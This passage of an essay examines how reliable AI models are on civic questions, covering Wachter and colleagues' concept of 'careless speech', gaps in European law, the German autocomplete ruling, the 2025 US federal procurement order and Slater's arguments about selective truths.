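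Flechtner disagrees with Enríquez and colleagues less than their titles suggest, since both want models to be tools for people who do their own reasoning. Tools that do a little of that reasoning are harder cases. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that rewrites official documents for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers judged that more than 90% of the sentences they examined from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, a sentence giving male life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years became a statement that baby boys "were expected to live 77 years". The new version is far easier to read, but life expectancy figures normally describe current death rates and don't predict how long today's babies will live. Someone therefore has to check that a simplified notice about the levy still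 means the same as the original.

People also have to be willing to take part in deliberations that use AI. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If these sceptics stay away, the deliberation will represent the public less well, even if the software is fair.

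### Careless speech and the law

Models get better training and tools only if developers choose to provide them. Wachter and colleagues think the law should require more, because existing law largely misses a kind of harm they call careless speech. A model produces careless speech when it answers a factual question in an authoritative tone but gets something subtly wrong, omits context, presents only one school of thought, shows no uncertainty, or leaves out references or gives misleading ones. The broadcasters' study of news answers found many faults of this sort.

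"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" borrows from Frankfurt's account of bullshit but suggests that the word doesn't quite fit language models. Developers train them partly for accuracy, so they aren't wholly indifferent to truth. Careless speech isn't disinformation either, because nobody intends to mislead.

The harm builds up over time. Wachter and colleagues compare it to the case of the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it by looking up words one at a time and keeping English sentence structure. Few people read the articles, so few corrected them, and they made a distinct language look like accented English. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it also treated Scots as accented English. The researchers don't prove that ChatGPT learned this from Wikipedia, but the example shows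 how an error could pass from a trusted source into a model and then into new text.

Harm of this kind is hard to take to court. Suppose 2,000 residents ask an assistant about the levy, and one answer in 50 leaves out a discount for pensioners. Forty people are misinformed, but none has lost enough to sue, and nobody can show which votes would have been different. Wachter and colleagues looked for a remedy in European law and found mostly gaps.

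| European law | What it mainly covers | Why careless speech tends to escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk uses, labelling of AI output, risks from the largest models | A label doesn't show whether an answer is true |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines that host other people's content | A model writes its own text, so its developer isn't a host |
| Product Liability Directive | Death, injury, damaged property and lost data | Being misinformed is none of these |
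| Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions and member states | It seldom binds private companies directly |

They also considered a proposed AI Liability Directive, but expected claimants to struggle to prove that a provider was at fault and that its model's answer had caused damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Narrower duties do exist for advertisers, who must describe goods accurately, and for scientists and journalists. The most useful precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a German businessman's name. Neither had any basis in fact. The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people expect them to have some real connection to the name. The court did not require Google to check every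 suggestion in advance, but once Google knew of a false one, it had to act and prevent similar ones.

An assistant's answers raise the same expectation more strongly. But the businessman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation. A candidate whom an assistant falsely called a fraudster could use this argument, but it would not cover false claims about a water levy if they harmed no one's reputation.

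Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty for providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a wide range of sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. On contentious subjects, they would also have to involve the people affected. The proposal does not specify how much carelessness would break the law, which a court would need to know. A regulator could more easily enforce specific parts of the duty, such as signalling uncertainty, citing references that support the claim, and correcting errors that users report.

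### Who would decide what is true

The obvious objection to a duty of truth is that somebody has to judge whether a provider has met it. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body, public or private, should be the arbiter. The duty they propose concerns how a provider investigates and justifies claims, and doesn't require agreement with an official body of knowledge. This works quite well for the price of the levy, which anyone can check in the council's notice, but less well for job losses. A regulator would have to decide whether an assistant that quotes the council's economist must also quote the café owner, and any answer involves judging whose evidence is good enough.

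Free speech law limits such a duty too. The European Convention on Human Rights protects many incorrect statements, and the European Court of Human Rights has generally declined to decide what is historically true, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial. American law is even more protective. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Courts may decide that a model's output deserves less protection than a person's speech. Even then, a company facing penalties for false answers about politics could stop answering political questions. Voters would lose a source from which, in experiments, people learned about as much as they did from search engines.

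The United States has tried a softer method, setting conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. To be truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The order covers only what the government buys, so companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else.

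Much of the order's truth-seeking condition resembles what Wachter and colleagues propose. Its neutrality condition is the problem, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour. When a government uses its opponents' ideas to define bias, companies have a reason to make their models favour its views. Companies usually sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, so the effect could reach people who have never dealt with a federal agency.

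The rules that followed were milder than the order's title suggested. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Sellers mostly had to provide documentation, such as a summary of how a model was built, and a way for users to report bad answers. These requirements are closer to transparency rules than to censorship. But a future administration could enforce the same wording quite differently, and a European regulator could do the same with a broad duty of truth.

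### Whether accuracy is enough

Even if training, rules and laws made assistants highly accurate, the assistants still wouldn't care about the truth. One reply is that this wouldn't matter. A railway departure board only needs to show the right times, and a resident who asks what the levy costs wants the right figure. On this view, indifference to truth matters only to the extent that it makes a source less reliable, so someone who has measured the reliability doesn't also need to know the motive.

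Slater, who co-wrote *ChatGPT is bullshit*, now argues in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* that fixing the false statements would leave other problems. An assistant can mislead by choosing which truths to mention, just as a person can by quoting accurate figures on crimes by immigrants and leaving out crimes by everyone else. It can also make a contested view look settled. For example, ChatGPT tends to describe the philosopher John Stuart Mill as believing people must always do whatever has the best consequences, because many books describe him that way. But Mill wrote that some good acts go beyond duty, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. A student who takes the standard account as fact may never look for other interpretations.

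Someone who thinks only reliability matters can accept part of this point and require more of a model than true sentences. An assistant that described the debate about Mill would be more accurate than one that reported only the majority view. Likewise, a fair summary of the crime figures would include the comparison.

Slater's worry about new ideas is harder to address. Suppose each of 50 residents has a 2% chance of thinking of an unusual but important objection to the levy, such as a cheaper way to reline the old pipes. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them raises it is about 64%. If 40 of them instead ask an assistant for the main arguments and repeat its list, which is accurate but omits the objection, the chance falls to about 18%. The council would be less likely to hear an important objection even if every letter it received were true. An assistant could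 help by asking residents what they had noticed about their own pipes, but a developer who measured only accuracy would have no reason to build it that way.

A model can also be accurate without anyone being accountable for what it says. Chrisman's idea of discursive integrity requires speakers to answer for what they say. Wachter and colleagues accept that a model can't bear legal duties, and would place those duties on the people and companies that build and use models. The German court similarly required Google to act on complaints about autocomplete, without considering whether the software was indifferent to truth.

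How much a model's indifference to truth matters depends on what the model is used for. A resident checking the date of a vote needs a reliable source and some way to report a mistake. When a council's finance officer defends a levy at a public meeting, figures prepared by a model may be as reliable as her own. Residents can also ask her where the figures came from and hold it against her if she doesn't know. They can't do that with an anonymous account on a town forum, even if it has never posted a false figure.
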